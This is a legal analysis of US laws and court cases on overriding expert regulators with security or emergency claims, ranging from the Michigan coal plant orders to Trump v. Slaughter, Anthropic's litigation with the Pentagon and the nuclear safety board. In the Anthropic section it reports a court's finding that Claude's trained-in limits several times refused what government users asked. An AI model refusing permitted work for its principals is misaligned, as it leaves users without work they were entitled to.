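Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to fill government orders before those of other customers, and allocate materials, services and facilities, when this is necessary or appropriate "to promote the national defense". The Act's definition of national defence includes energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure. The president can use these powers without an emergency declaration, but most of them expire unless Congress renews the Act every few years.

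A priority order can require a factory to fill one contract before others. It does not excuse the factory from its safety permits, although the Act protects companies from some damages claims that result from obeying an order. In April 2020, after local health officials had closed meatpacking plants with Covid-19 outbreaks, Trump invoked the Act and gave the Agriculture Secretary authority over meat supplies. Many plants reopened. The order put pressure on the health officials but did not cancel their powers. When workers' families sued Tyson Foods, the company argued that it had kept operating at the government's direction, but two federal appeals courts rejected the argument.

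### War and military reactors in nuclear law

Under the Atomic Energy Act, when Congress declares war or a national emergency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may suspend licences, take back nuclear material or order a licensed reactor to run. The expert commission must first find this necessary for "the common defense and security", and the government must pay the owners fair compensation. A president cannot trigger this provision alone. Congress last declared war in 1942, twelve years before it wrote the provision.

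The other provision, which Trump relied on for the Army, lets the president authorise the Defense Department to build or acquire a reactor for military purposes and run it without an NRC licence. The authorisation requires no war or emergency and need not expire. Safety then depends heavily on how strictly each service polices itself. The Navy's reactors have always run outside the civilian licensing system and have an excellent safety record. The Army's record is worse. Its SL-1 reactor in Idaho, which also needed no civilian licence, exploded in January 1961 and killed three operators.

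The exemption leaves the NRC's authority over civilian reactors intact. Its scope depends on the meaning of "military purposes", and a court can examine a president's claim that the phrase extends to a private data centre.

### The endangered species exemption

The Endangered Species Act has a much blunter security clause. Federal agencies must consult government biologists before approving work that might threaten a protected species' survival. If the biologists' findings block the work, a committee of senior officials can grant an exemption. Normally at least five members must vote for it, after finding, among other things, that the project has no reasonable alternative. George H. W. Bush allegedly told this committee how to vote.

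The security clause gives the Endangered Species Committee no discretion. The committee "shall grant" an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds one necessary "for reasons of national security". Nobody had used the clause before 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026).

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the first such finding on 13 March 2026, during the war with Iran. He then asked for a meeting as soon as practicable, and on 31 March the committee exempted all oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico (Federal Register, 2026). The vote was unanimous. Hegseth told the members that the issue was "our ability to power our military and protect our nation" (The Washington Times, 2026).

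The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf* (2026) notes that Hegseth focused on lawsuits over the biologists' opinions. He argued that the uncertainty these lawsuits caused threatened military operations and readiness, but he did not find that protections for whales or turtles had stopped any particular well. The exemption weakens the basis for such lawsuits, so his security claim displaced some of the courts' supervision as well as the biologists' judgement.

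Opponents answered in a complaint, Earthjustice's *Groups Sue Over Exemption of All Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026), that Gulf production was at record levels with the protections in place. This is strong evidence against the claim that the exemption was necessary. A defender could reply that record peacetime output may still be too little in a war, and that a lawsuit could still stop drilling later. The NRDC, another environmental group, challenges Hegseth's finding directly in its *First Amended Complaint for Vacatur and Declaratory Relief* (2026). The finding is a more important target than the committee's decision, because the committee can say that the law gave it no choice.

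The committee kept some of the biologists' work by defining the exempt activities to include protective measures they had recommended. But an exemption can be permanent for the activity it covers, so the end of the war would not automatically restore the consultations.

### From finding to lawsuit at a Michigan coal plant

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary declare an electricity emergency and order a power plant to run. Congress gave this authority to the Federal Power Commission, an independent expert body, in 1935. In 1977, decades before Trump took office, Congress moved it to the new Energy Department. The commission's successor, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), kept most of the commission's regulatory work.

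Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, planned to close its old J.H. Campbell coal plant on 31 May 2025 and had spent several years arranging replacements. The state's Public Service Commission approved the plan, as did the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid across 15 states. Both bodies had expert staff and had examined the risk of power cuts. They accepted that the new sources would meet reliability standards and more than replace the lost power, according to the D.C. Circuit appeals court's later ruling in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026).

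On 23 May 2025, eight days before the plant's planned closure, Energy Secretary Chris Wright found that an emergency existed and ordered the plant to stay available. Such a finding takes little drafting. In the Department of Energy's later *Order No. 202-26-39* (2026), Wright determined that an emergency existed "due to a sudden increase in demand or a shortage" of energy or facilities, which largely repeats the statute's wording.

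Because such an order can conflict with environmental law, it lasts at most 90 days, and the owner is not liable for pollution violations that result from obeying it. The Secretary can renew it with a new finding and doesn't need anyone else's agreement. Wright did so in August and November 2025 and in February, May and August 2026.

Opponents cannot go straight to court. They must first ask the department to reconsider. Earthjustice's *Appellate Brief on DOE's Unlawful Orders* gives the dates for the first order:

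- On 28 July 2025 the department gave notice that the requests had failed automatically, because it had not acted on them in time.
- On 8 September it answered the objections. The order had expired in August, and a second was in force.
- The second order expired in November, and the department answered the objections to it on 21 January 2026.

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and environmental groups challenged the first order in the federal appeals court in Washington. Rives (2026) reported that at the hearing on 15 May 2026, the judges pressed lawyers on both sides about how to define an energy emergency and what warrants federal intervention. The definition matters because if a Secretary could declare an emergency simply by disagreeing with MISO and the state commission, their work would be only advisory.

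All three judges ruled against the department on 11 September. Judge Cornelia Pillard reasoned that an emergency, in ordinary English, calls for immediate action. Congress placed section 202(c) after two provisions that rely on states and utilities to prevent shortages, which suggests that Congress meant the federal power to be a last resort. She also reasoned that states have decided for almost a century which plants to build and close. The department may therefore act only on a risk of substantial harm that "calls for immediate action by DOE in particular", not one that the states can handle. Pillard wrote that the department's view would let it choose its preferred power sources in any state.

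The plant kept running after the ruling because the order the court struck down had expired more than a year earlier and the sixth order was still in force. The department asked all the court's judges to rehear the case. Cedar News' *Energy Department Asks Full Court to Rehear Michigan Coal Case* (2026) quotes its argument that the law did not require it to "subordinate, delay, or defer" to states or utilities. On 13 November, before the court answered, the department issued a seventh order, which runs to 12 February 2027. The court then refused the rehearing, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Federal Court Denies DOE Rehearing on Campbell Coal Plant Order* (2026).

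Wright's argument about reliability has some support. In the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026), he said that keeping such plants available had "prevented blackouts and likely saved lives", and the department pointed to power demand during Winter Storm Fern. The department's first order cited an assessment in which the national grid reliability body had rated MISO's risk as "elevated".

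However, The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026) notes that the same body lowered the risk to "normal" for summer 2026, without counting the plants the orders had kept open. An extra plant nearly always makes a blackout a little less likely. If that were enough to count as an emergency, a Secretary could stop any plant from closing. Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) lists similar orders the department has already issued for plants in Washington state, Indiana and Colorado.

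The orders also cost the government very little. Customers pay most of the bill. FERC, which had no vote on the emergency, approved a method in August 2025 for dividing the costs of the first order. Inside Climate News reports that a lawyer for Consumers Energy put the net cost at $43 million by May 2026. Walton (2026), in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*, reports that by November the company said it had spent more than $300 million on keeping the plant open. Congress did not have to vote on any of this money, so it could not use its control over spending as leverage.

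### Which laws suspend a decision

| Law | Trigger | Who makes the finding | What it displaces | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | A national emergency, undefined | President | Nothing by itself; opens powers in other laws | One year, renewable | Congress by joint resolution, subject to veto; courts, narrowly |
| IEEPA | A declared emergency over an unusual foreign threat | President | Ordinary trade and financial rules for foreign dealings; not tariff law | As long as the emergency | Courts; Congress by ending the emergency |
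| Defense Production Act | Needs of national defence | President or a delegate | A company's choice of customers and use of supplies | Until withdrawn, or until the power expires | Courts; Congress at renewal |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | War or an electricity emergency | Energy Secretary | State-approved closures, and environmental rules that conflict with the order | 90 days if it conflicts with environmental law, renewable | The department first, then a federal appeals court |
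| Atomic Energy Act, war or emergency | A declaration by Congress | NRC | Licences and owners' control of reactors | The war or emergency | Courts |
| Atomic Energy Act, military reactors | A military purpose | President | The need for an NRC licence | No limit | Courts, on whether the exemption applies |
| Endangered Species Act | National security | Defense Secretary | Consultation with biologists, and the committee's own judgement | Can be permanent | Courts; how far they can review the finding is in dispute |

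Only some of these laws suspend an expert's decision outright. The endangered species clause goes furthest, because it requires the committee to act and removes the legal force of the biologists' conclusions. An order under section 202(c) suspends a state-approved closure for a limited time. Under the wartime nuclear provision, a licence can also be suspended, but by the regulator that issued it.

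IEEPA, the Defense Production Act and the military reactor exemption let the president act in areas adjacent to a regulator's own, while the regulator's decisions remain valid. Neither IEEPA nor the Defense Production Act contains a general waiver of safety licences, so a company that received a priority order for a civilian reactor would still need the NRC's approval. However, the president can bypass the regulator if the president can reclassify the activity, for example by turning a commercial reactor into a military one.

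### Why Congress passes such laws

Regulators are slow by design because they publish proposals, take comments and hear objections. That process is poorly suited to deciding quickly which power plant must run during an ice storm. Congress cannot foresee every crisis, but when it writes an emergency power into law in advance, it can set a trigger and an expiry date, the kind of limits that reassured Robert Jackson in the steel case.

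Emergency powers can also settle a conflict between regulators. In August 2005 the owner of a coal plant in Alexandria, Virginia, shut it down because of local air pollution, which left central Washington dependent on two power lines. The capital's utility regulator asked for federal help, and the Energy Department ordered the plant to operate. An environmental regulator had assessed the pollution and a utility regulator had assessed the risk of a blackout, and someone had to choose between their judgments. In Michigan, no regulator asked for help. The experts on both the grid and the state's needs had approved the closure, and Wright replaced their estimate of the risk with his own.

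The security clause for endangered species also has a reasonable purpose. If a protected animal blocked an urgent military operation, few people would want a committee to spend months on alternatives. But Congress set no deadline, standard of evidence or limit on the size of the project, and Hegseth used the clause for an entire industry across the Gulf.

### Limits that have worked

Specific wording in the statutes has been the most effective limit on these powers so far. Judges who might hesitate to call a president's emergency false have said that "regulate" does not mean "tax", and that an electricity emergency must be one that needs immediate federal action. The endangered species clause gives judges much less to interpret, because nearly all of it depends on what the Defense Secretary "finds".

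Expiry dates have worked less well than lawmakers probably hoped. The 90-day limit on Wright's orders did not stop him keeping the Campbell plant open for a year and a half. But he had to make a public finding each time he renewed an order, and critics can use those findings to show that the predicted emergency changed from a summer shortage to a condition the department expected to last for years. An annual renewal under the National Emergencies Act produces much less evidence, because the president does not have to argue the case again.

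A limit on who may act can be stronger than either. The president cannot use the wartime nuclear provision without Congress, and even then the NRC makes the finding. But a slow or divided Congress could leave a real danger unaddressed.

Delay weakens every limit that depends on the courts. The Michigan case took almost 16 months from the first order to the ruling, about five times as long as the order lasted. Later challengers can start from Pillard's definition of an emergency, though. After the seventh order, the environmental groups said they were "evaluating all legal options". A quick decision against that order would restrain the department more than the first ruling did.

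## What courts have stopped and what they have allowed

The judges in the Michigan coal case ruled on what Congress meant by an emergency, not on whether the state was short of electricity. The Supreme Court took a similar approach in its leading case on presidential power, decided in 1952. That case is still the best precedent for an expert body whose consent a statute requires. The Court's rulings on dismissals, security clearances and secret evidence help such a body much less.

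### The steel seizure

In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea and the steelworkers' union about to strike, Defense Secretary Robert Lovett warned that a stoppage would endanger the war effort. Hours before the strike, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Truman reported this to Congress the next day, and Congress took no action. The companies sued, and a district judge ruled for them three weeks later. On 2 June the Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

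When Congress wrote the Taft-Hartley Act on labour disputes in 1947, it rejected an amendment that would have let the government seize plants in an emergency. It instead let courts delay a strike for up to 80 days, a procedure that Truman did not use. Two other statutes allowed the government to take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met those conditions.

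Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has influenced later judges more than the majority's has. He sorted presidential acts into three categories:

1. The president acts with Congress's express or implied authority. Presidential power is then at its greatest, because it includes everything that Congress can delegate.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the result is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
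3. The president acts against Congress's express or implied will. Presidential power is then at its "lowest ebb", and the president can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson placed the seizure in the third category. Truman had relied on his position as commander in chief, but Jackson answered that this put him in charge of the armed forces, not the country's industries, and that the Constitution leaves supplying those forces to Congress. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, dissenting, thought the danger to the troops justified a temporary seizure until Congress could act. The majority did not deny that a strike might hurt the war effort, but Truman lost because Congress had declined to give him the power to seize the mills. He gave the mills back, and the strike lasted more than seven weeks.

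Jackson's categories make the wording of an expert body's statute decisive. When Truman rejected the GAC's advice in 1950, the 1946 Act put him in the first category. If the Act had required the committee's consent, the same order would have fallen into the third category.

A president can still win in court after defying a statute. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let Americans born in Jerusalem have Israel recorded as their birthplace in their passports, because only the president may recognise foreign governments. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in dissent that the Court had never before accepted a president's direct defiance of Congress in foreign affairs. The Court has not decided whether Congress may require a board's consent before a weapon is built. Justice Jackson's point in *Youngstown* that Congress supplies the armed forces suggests that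 it may, since building a weapon is closer to procurement than to commanding troops.

### From *Humphrey's Executor* to *Slaughter*

Presidents seldom need to defy a board's statute if they can choose its members, and most of the recent litigation has been about dismissals. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court upheld Woodrow Wilson's dismissal of a postmaster, although a statute required the Senate's consent. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, it ruled unanimously against Franklin Roosevelt, who had dismissed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) two years into a seven-year term without giving a cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary.

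Justice George Sutherland distinguished the postmaster's case by describing the FTC's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". He reasoned that the commission helped Congress by investigating and helped the courts by recommending remedies, and that it exercised no part of the executive power. Expert commissions relied on this ruling for ninety years, but it always suited security bodies poorly, because supervising a weapons laboratory is hard to describe as helping Congress or a court.

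Trump's dismissals in 2025 brought the precedent back to the Court. According to the Congressional Research Service, members of at least eight independent agencies sued. Lower courts, following *Humphrey's Executor*, reinstated Gwynne Wilcox at the National Labor Relations Board and Cathy Harris at the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' appeals. In May 2025, in *Trump v. Wilcox*, the Supreme Court suspended those orders while the cases continued. It thought the government would probably show that both boards exercised "considerable executive power". It also thought that letting a dismissed official still use that power risked more harm than keeping a wrongly dismissed one out of office.

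This interim order mattered almost as much as a final ruling, because it let a president dismiss officials first and litigate afterwards. The Court also thought the Merit Systems Protection Board probably exercised executive power, even though that board mainly rules on how federal agencies treat their own employees. This weakens an argument that designers of a security board might make, that their board would not be enforcing the law against anybody because it would regulate only the government's own project.

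In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Congress could not protect FTC commissioners from dismissal, and it overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law "against private parties". The Congressional Research Service concludes that the president can probably now dismiss the members of dozens of similar commissions at will.

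The majority left several matters open, and some of them could help an expert body:

- Bodies without executive power. Roberts distinguished the power to enforce the law from work "of an investigative and informative nature" that helps Congress to legislate. He wrote that Congress may create independent agencies for that purpose. A board that inspected a programme and reported to Congress might therefore keep its independence, but it could not stop the programme.
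- Inferior officers. These are officials who work under a superior whom the president appointed. The Court has twice let Congress limit the removal of such officers when a department head appoints them, and it did not say in *Slaughter* whether those decisions survive.
- Special courts. The justices did not rule on judges outside the ordinary judiciary, such as those of the Tax Court.
- An agency's powers. Paul, Weiss notes that the Court did not decide whether the FTC's powers can stand without the protection that Congress attached to them.

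In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that patent judges, who are inferior officers, could not issue final decisions that no superior in the executive branch could review. If the same rule applied to a safety board, the exception for inferior officers might let its members keep their jobs after refusing consent, but a cabinet secretary could overturn the refusal.

The unanswered question about powers matters more for a board with a veto. If a court struck out the members' protection from removal but kept the veto, the president could replace them with people who would consent. If the court struck out the veto too, the programme would not need anyone's consent.

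### The Federal Reserve exception

On the day of the *Slaughter* ruling, the Court let Lisa Cook keep her seat on the Federal Reserve's board. Trump had told her in August 2025 that he was removing her over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. Fed governors serve fourteen-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". The government did not challenge that protection, but argued that Trump had sufficient cause and that no court could review his judgement.

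The justices rejected this argument by five votes to four in *Trump v. Cook*. They held that courts may review a president's claim to have cause, and may keep a governor in office during the review (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*, 2026). Trump also had to give Cook notice of the evidence and a chance to answer it, though a written exchange might be enough. Otherwise, Roberts wrote, the protection would turn into "at-will employment" (quoted in Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026). The Court did not decide whether the allegations were true or serious enough to justify removal.

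The majority upheld the Fed's protection on historical grounds. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, dissented because she saw "serious tension" between the two rulings.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that the Court may look for founding-era precursors, like the first Banks of the United States, when it considers other agencies. Steamboat inspection, an old example of safety regulation, is a weak precursor because Congress first provided for inspectors in 1838, half a century after the founding. Congress had federal judges appoint the inspectors but did not make them an independent commission.

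*Cook* also shows that a board member can keep working while she contests her removal if the board's protection survives. Cook kept voting throughout her lawsuit, whereas Rebecca Slaughter spent most of hers out of office. A president cannot remove a member the night before a vote if he must first show cause, disclose evidence and wait for a reply.

### Why these rulings reach security bodies

None of the officials dismissed in these cases worked on national security. The FTC polices business practices, and the Fed sets interest rates. But the majority in *Slaughter* relied on the president's control of all executive power, and that reasoning also covers nuclear regulators. The NRC regulates private companies, as the FTC does, so the legal limits on removing its commissioners would probably be struck down too, although no court has ruled on them.

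The ruling also removes a chance for courts to test a security claim. Before *Slaughter*, a president who wanted to dismiss a commissioner over a security dispute had to show neglect or misconduct, and a court could ask for the evidence. Now the president can dismiss the commissioner without giving a reason.

In Jackson's terms, the Court denied Congress a say over the removal of these officials, but not over reactors. A statute that forbids an action without a board's consent is therefore still enforceable after *Slaughter*, although the president can now choose who gives that consent.

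### Clearances

A president can also leave an expert in office but cut off their access to classified information. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court made that hard to challenge. Thomas Egan was a labourer at a base in Washington state where the Navy refitted Trident submarines. In 1983 the Navy denied him a security clearance because of past convictions, two of them undisclosed, and a former drinking problem. It then dismissed him because his job required a clearance. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, from which Trump later dismissed Harris.

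The justices ruled five to three that the board could not review the Navy's reasons for denying the clearance. It could check only whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had denied it and whether the Navy had followed the required procedures. Justice Harry Blackmun reasoned that granting a clearance means predicting whether someone might disclose secrets, and that outsiders are badly placed to judge that prediction. He also wrote that the president's authority over secret information comes mainly from the Constitution and exists "quite apart from any explicit congressional grant".

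Blackmun wrote that judges are reluctant to intervene in security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". This leaves room for a statute that gives board members a right to see particular files, or an independent hearing before they lose access. The Supreme Court has not decided how far such a statute could go. A president would argue that it interferes with a constitutional power, while Congress could point out that it has regulated atomic secrets since 1946.

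Courts have also allowed constitutional claims to proceed. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the CIA had dismissed an employee after he told it he was gay. The Supreme Court held that he could not challenge the dismissal under ordinary administrative law, but that a judge could hear his constitutional claims because Congress had not clearly ruled them out. An adviser who loses a clearance may therefore do better with evidence of discrimination or retaliation than with an argument that the decision was mistaken.

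### State secrets

In October 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment. The dead included three civilian engineers, whose widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused to give it even to the judge, who then ruled for the widows. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court reversed that result by six votes to three and set out how such disputes should run:

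1. The head of the department that controls the information must claim the privilege formally, after considering the matter personally.
2. The judge must ask whether there is a "reasonable danger" that disclosure would expose military matters that ought to stay secret.
3. If the circumstances satisfy the judge that there is, the judge should not insist on reading the documents, even in private.
4. Once the privilege applies, no need for the evidence can outweigh it.

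The widows settled. In 2000 the daughter of one of the engineers found the declassified report, which described maintenance failures and gave no details of the secret equipment. The families asked the courts to reopen the case, but a federal appeals court refused in 2005, reasoning that the Air Force could have been trying to protect information about the bomber itself. That may be true, but a judge who had read the report in 1950 could have weighed the Air Force's secrecy claim against what the report contained.

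*Reynolds* would hurt a board most in a dispute over facts. Suppose a statute required the board's consent once a secret system passed a danger threshold, and officials denied that it had. The test results would be the best evidence, and the government could keep them out of court. If officials instead admitted going ahead without consent but argued that they did not need it, a judge could interpret the statute without seeing any secrets. Congress can make the second kind of case more likely by tying the board's consent to an easily proved event, such as the start of a test or the transfer of money.

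### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Two courts reviewed a security claim about AI in 2026 and reached opposite conclusions. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its contract terms barred using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons operating without human control. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop the restrictions because it did not think its models were safe for those uses.

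On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. This designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its contracts and its contractors' work. Hegseth issued two designations under different statutes, and Anthropic (2026) said in a court brief that it had to challenge them separately.

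In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's whole rationale was a four-page memo that officials wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The government had also backed away from its main technical argument, that Anthropic had secret access to models already running on military systems. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining argument was that officials could no longer trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

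Lin tested that claim against the government's own conduct, which did not require her to make military judgements. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. Just after the designation, a senior Pentagon official said that a new contract was "very close". The White House later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. Lin concluded that officials did not believe the company was a saboteur and that they had punished it for public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the statute and that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the designation. She rejected Anthropic's broader claim about the separation of powers and accepted that the Pentagon could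 choose any AI supplier.

A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas relied on the fact that Anthropic trains limits into its models. Those limits had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also argued over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation abroad, and the Pentagon was left unsure whether the model would perform when needed. Katsas held that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions, and that a chance to respond after the decision was enough.

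Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. Differences in how the statutes define that risk may help explain why the Washington and California cases had different results. The law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system, while the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an adversary. An American company that openly states its restrictions fits the first definition more easily than the second, though calling those restrictions manipulation is still a stretch.

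The judges also disagreed about the facts. Lin found that the best-known refusal involved a health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also found that the company could not enforce its contract terms through the version built for security agencies. These findings weaken the Pentagon's case but do not remove its concern that training could affect how a model behaves in combat.

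The Washington court had refused in April to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against judicial control over how the military obtains AI during a war. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought they would probably agree, because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The California ruling may not be final either, since Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the government was likely to appeal.

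Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* argues that judges should defer to security judgements based on real expertise, but not to those that disguise another motive. That distinction would help an expert body, because its findings could show that officials had ignored the relevant expertise. Thayer (2026), who supports the Pentagon, accepts part of this argument. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* criticises Lin for giving too little weight to the military's need for certainty, but agrees that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review".

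A government board could not use Anthropic's best argument, however. The company won in California because it had a right to criticise the government in public. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. Writing safety reports is part of a board member's official duties, so a president who punished a member for an unwelcome report might not be violating the member's right to free speech.

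### Who can sue

Courts hear a case only if the person bringing it has standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. When a president overrides a board, the people who know most about the override often have no such injury.

A dismissed board member can sue over the loss of salary and office. The board itself usually can't sue, because most agencies depend on the Justice Department to represent them in court, and its lawyers answer to the president. Members of Congress also have difficulty suing. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court held that six of them could not challenge a statute that they said had weakened Congress's power, because the loss was not personal to them.

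Companies can sue when an override costs them money, as the steel companies and Anthropic did. So can organisations that depend on federal grants. Lawfare describes how broadcasters such as Radio Free Asia won early court orders after Trump cut off money that Congress had provided. But an override often benefits the company that the board was regulating. A reactor builder that avoids an NRC review, for example, has no reason to sue.

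The remaining potential challengers are people who live with the risk. In *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court held that neighbours of planned reactors had standing because the plants would warm nearby lakes and release small amounts of radiation. Standing does not guarantee a hearing, though. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Court turned away a state and a landowner who wanted to challenge a licence for storing nuclear waste, because they had not become parties to the commission's proceeding. It is even harder to sue over a danger shared by the whole country, since courts usually want an injury that sets the plaintiff apart. A state may have the best chance. In 2007 the Court let Massachusetts sue the Environmental Protection Agency over climate change, partly because the state was losing coastline.

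Secrecy can defeat even a plaintiff who is probably right. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged a surveillance programme. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because they could not prove that the government would intercept their communications, and only the government knew whose it would intercept. Edward Snowden's disclosures later helped Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, persuade an appeals court that it had a plausible claim of injury and so had standing to sue. The government then invoked state secrets, and the same court ended the case in 2021 without Wikimedia getting the evidence it needed to win.

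Plaintiffs must also find an official whose decision a court can review. *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) concerned an independent commission that Congress set up to recommend which military bases to close. Opponents of closing the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard argued that officials had violated the procedures in the base-closure statute. The Supreme Court refused to review the closure because the final decision belonged to the president, as Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* explains. Panels of the appeals court in Washington have since applied *Dalton* more widely to block constitutional claims that depend on the president having exceeded a statute. Notice & Comment calls this reading "unmoored" from the precedent. Until the Supreme Court settles the point, a statute that places a duty on a named agency will be easier to enforce than one that leaves the final decision to the president.

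### Which challenges succeed

Challengers have been most successful when they could point to a clear statute, as in the cases over the steel mills, the Michigan coal plant and the tariffs in *Learning Resources*. Judges could then rule against the executive without deciding whether the danger was real. Cook won largely because the statute entitled her to notice and a hearing.

Individual rights have been the other main basis for successful challenges. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers keep publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, although the government said this would harm national security. Lin's ruling also rests on individual rights, but the appeals court's decision shows that such claims are less reliable. If judges accept the government's description of a dispute as a disagreement over a contract, they may never consider whether the government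 punished speech.

Challenges that fail usually ask a judge to decide that the executive has misjudged a risk. An expert body may be right about the risk and still lose, because courts are most reluctant to rule on the very question it is expert in. It has a much better chance if Congress has required officials to obtain its consent, because the judge then has to decide only whether they did.

How quickly courts act also depends on how visible the override is. The steel case took 55 days from seizure to final ruling, while the *Slaughter* litigation took about fifteen months. The steel companies could go to court at once in 1952 because Truman had announced the seizure on radio and television. If officials ignored a board inside a classified programme, the board's members might be the only outsiders who knew.

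## Boards that already oversee secret programmes

Several governments already let outside experts or judges into classified programmes, with clearances and a legal right to see files. Some of these bodies have forced secret programmes to change, and a few have refused permission and had their refusal hold, so secrecy alone does not necessarily defeat oversight. Where they failed, the cause was more often a vacant seat, a misleading application or an official who never asked for approval. Their record is also relevant to newer proposals. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), for example, recommends a board of experts with binding powers for a government AGI project.

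### Nuclear weapons plants

The Energy Department largely judged the safety of its own weapons plants until 1988, when Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), with seats for five experts in nuclear safety. The board cannot stop work or fine anyone, but it can send the Energy Secretary formal recommendations. The Secretary need not follow them, as Exchange Monitor notes, but must by law answer each one publicly and give reasons for any rejection. If the board repeats a rejected recommendation, the Secretary must make a final decision and report it to Congress.

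Energy secretaries have accepted most of the board's recommendations. In 2009 it warned that a fire after an earthquake at PF-4, the plutonium building at Los Alamos, could expose people nearby to more than a hundred times the department's guideline dose. The department agreed to reduce the risk. In 2019 Secretary Rick Perry rejected a recommendation about accidents at the Savannah River plant that handles tritium for weapons, because he thought existing plans were enough. The board repeated its advice but could not compel him to follow it.

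The board's members and staff hold clearances, so classification has seldom prevented their access. In May 2018 the department instead restricted it through an administrative order, Order 140.1, which let officials withhold drafts and internal deliberations and removed lower-hazard buildings from the board's oversight. The order also defined the public as people beyond the site boundary, which excluded the plants' own workers. The department described this as a clarification of roles. Board members objected in public hearings that the order contradicted their statute. Congress sided with them in December 2019, strengthening the board's right of access and confirming that its oversight covered workers' safety. The department rewrote the order the following year.

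Congress could restore the board's access, but only the president can nominate its members. The board lost its quorum of three in October 2023, under President Biden, regained it when Patricia Lee arrived in September 2024, and lost it again when the chair, Joyce Connery, retired in January 2025. The DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025) noted that the board had not had all five members since before the pandemic. Acting chairman Thomas Summers left when his term ended in October 2025, leaving Lee, whose term runs to October 2027, as the only member, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025).

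The law that restored the board's access made this problem worse. It also stopped most members from staying on after their terms expired, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. Summers could have stayed if that would have preserved a quorum, but the board no longer had one.

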